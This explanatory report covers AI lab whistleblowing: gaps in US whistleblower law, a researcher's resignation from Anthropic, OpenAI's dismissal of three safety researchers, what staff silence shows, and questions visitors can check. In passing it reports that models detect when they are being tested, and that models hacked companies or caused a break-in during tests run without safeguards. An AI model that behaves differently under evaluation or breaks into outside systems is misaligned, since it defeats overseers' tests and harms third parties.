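OpenAI released former staff from these promises in 2024. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements, and that October it committed in its safety policy not to use them to stop people from raising safety concerns. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

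The United States has no single whistleblower law. Legal protection for an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement to warn the public depends on who the employee is and what they report. The table draws mostly on the account by Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection.

| Law | What it protects | Main gap for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Reports of a "substantial and specific" danger | Covers only government employees |
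| Most state laws | Reports of illegal conduct | Many AI risks are legal |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of a danger that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and of breaches of the law itself | Covers only staff who handle serious safety risks, and not what they tell the press |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Reports of a "substantial and specific" danger by AI company staff | Still a bill in August 2026 |

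Unlike most states, New York protects employees who report more than illegal conduct. But California's law matters more here, because Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco. An employee in California who thought a test was badly monitored, as two OpenAI employees reportedly did, might struggle to show that more than 50 people were in danger.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that autumn.

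Even a good law would leave employees with the problem of proving why they were fired. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Her former colleagues can't easily find out who is right, and some may decide not to risk raising objections themselves.

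### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

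It is hard to doubt that Coxon meant what he wrote. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months and that Coxon left after four, so he gave up the shares he would have received. He pointed out that he no longer had any reason to talk up the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

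Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he was worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Fortune's headline referred to what he had seen in three years at the lab, but he had spent most of those years at OpenAI.

His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was breaking its own rules or was worse than its rivals. It is better evidence of the pressures on all of these companies. Coxon, who had worked at two of them and was no longer paid by either, said that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead.

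Coxon also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that researchers see this every day. Others can check this claim. A visitor who wants to know whether a company's safety tests mean much could learn more from it than from the rest of his posts.

The resignation may have done more good than its content suggests. Four days later Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, which Ough describes as a response to the alarm Coxon caused. Amodei may already have been planning this, but if not, one employee who had worked there for four months got outsiders a good deal more access than years of friendly visits had.

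### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang about three weeks after Coxon resigned, and the Wall Street Journal reported it on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It also said that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations, but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with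 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected somebody had leaked model designs to an outside expert. Police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to be nervous about leaks.

The researchers gave their side in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October:

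- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining the break-in. The company was still writing its rules for such investigations at the time, and he says he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before he shared anything.
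- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for its removal, that the IT department failed to act, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

All three deny leaking to the press. According to Forlini, Korbak wrote separately on X that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni also wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

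Both sides may be sincere. The researchers could have followed their team's habits while breaking a written rule, and managers could honestly have seen private messages to an outsider as a leak. A company that was punishing its critics would also say that they had mishandled information, so OpenAI's statement does little to show whether it was doing that. The researchers' good reputation doesn't help much either, since well-meaning people often share too much. It would help to see the policy as it stood in September, the messages that OpenAI objected to, and how it treated staff who made similar mistakes on subjects other than safety. The House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them.

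The dismissals could frighten other staff even if OpenAI was right to make them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Employees who don't know the rules will tend to be very cautious and to avoid outside safety researchers. OpenAI could fix much of this by publishing clear rules on what staff may say to evaluators, which the three also asked for.

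### What silence shows

When a friend of lab staff cites their silence as evidence that nothing is badly wrong, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely staff would be to speak up about a serious problem.

Suppose a company has a serious safety problem, and each of the four conditions has a 50% chance of holding for any one employee, given that the earlier ones hold. That employee then has about a 6% chance (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) of speaking out. If staff at a safe company never raise a false alarm, an outsider who was 50% confident that the company is safe should be only 51.6% confident after one employee stays silent.

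The silence of many employees would be much stronger evidence of safety if each decided independently whether to speak. With 50 such employees, the chance that none would speak up at an unsafe company is about 4%, so the outsider who heard nothing could be 96% confident that the company is safe. But the same confidentiality agreement covers all 50, and one dismissal can frighten the whole team into silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody is free to speak. Silence would then be at least half as likely at an unsafe company as at a safe one, so the outsider's confidence could not rise above 67%, however many employees said nothing.

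Silence from OpenAI's safety staff is therefore weaker evidence after October 2026 than it was before. A company can likewise make its staff's silence more reassuring by making it easy for them to speak. If former employees have kept their shares without signing anything and still have no complaints, that is some evidence of safety.

### Questions with answers that others can check

A visitor who has an hour with an employee can ask about things the employee knows. The best questions are about specific past events and have answers that another person or a document can confirm.

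| Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| When your team runs an unreleased model, which safeguards are switched on? | Ask outside evaluators, and compare with the company's incident reports |
| Before the last serious incident, did anyone warn that it could happen? What did managers reply? | Ask former staff, and look for the warning in the company's published account |
| How much computing power did your team ask for this year, and how much did it get? | Ask someone else on the team separately |
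| May you talk to an outside evaluator without a manager present? Where is that written down? | Ask to see the rule, and ask evaluators whether the company follows it |
| What would you have to sign if you left, and what would happen to your shares? | Read the agreement, or ask someone who left recently |
| Who has left your team in the past year? | Contact them |

The question about safeguards is a good one to start with because companies have already answered part of it publicly. OpenAI has said it intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. An employee who says the same protections always apply inside the company is either misinformed or misleading the visitor.

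Some staff will say they aren't allowed to answer. This is often true and doesn't count against them, since careful companies also have secrets. The visitor can ask who is allowed to know, then ask that person what they found.
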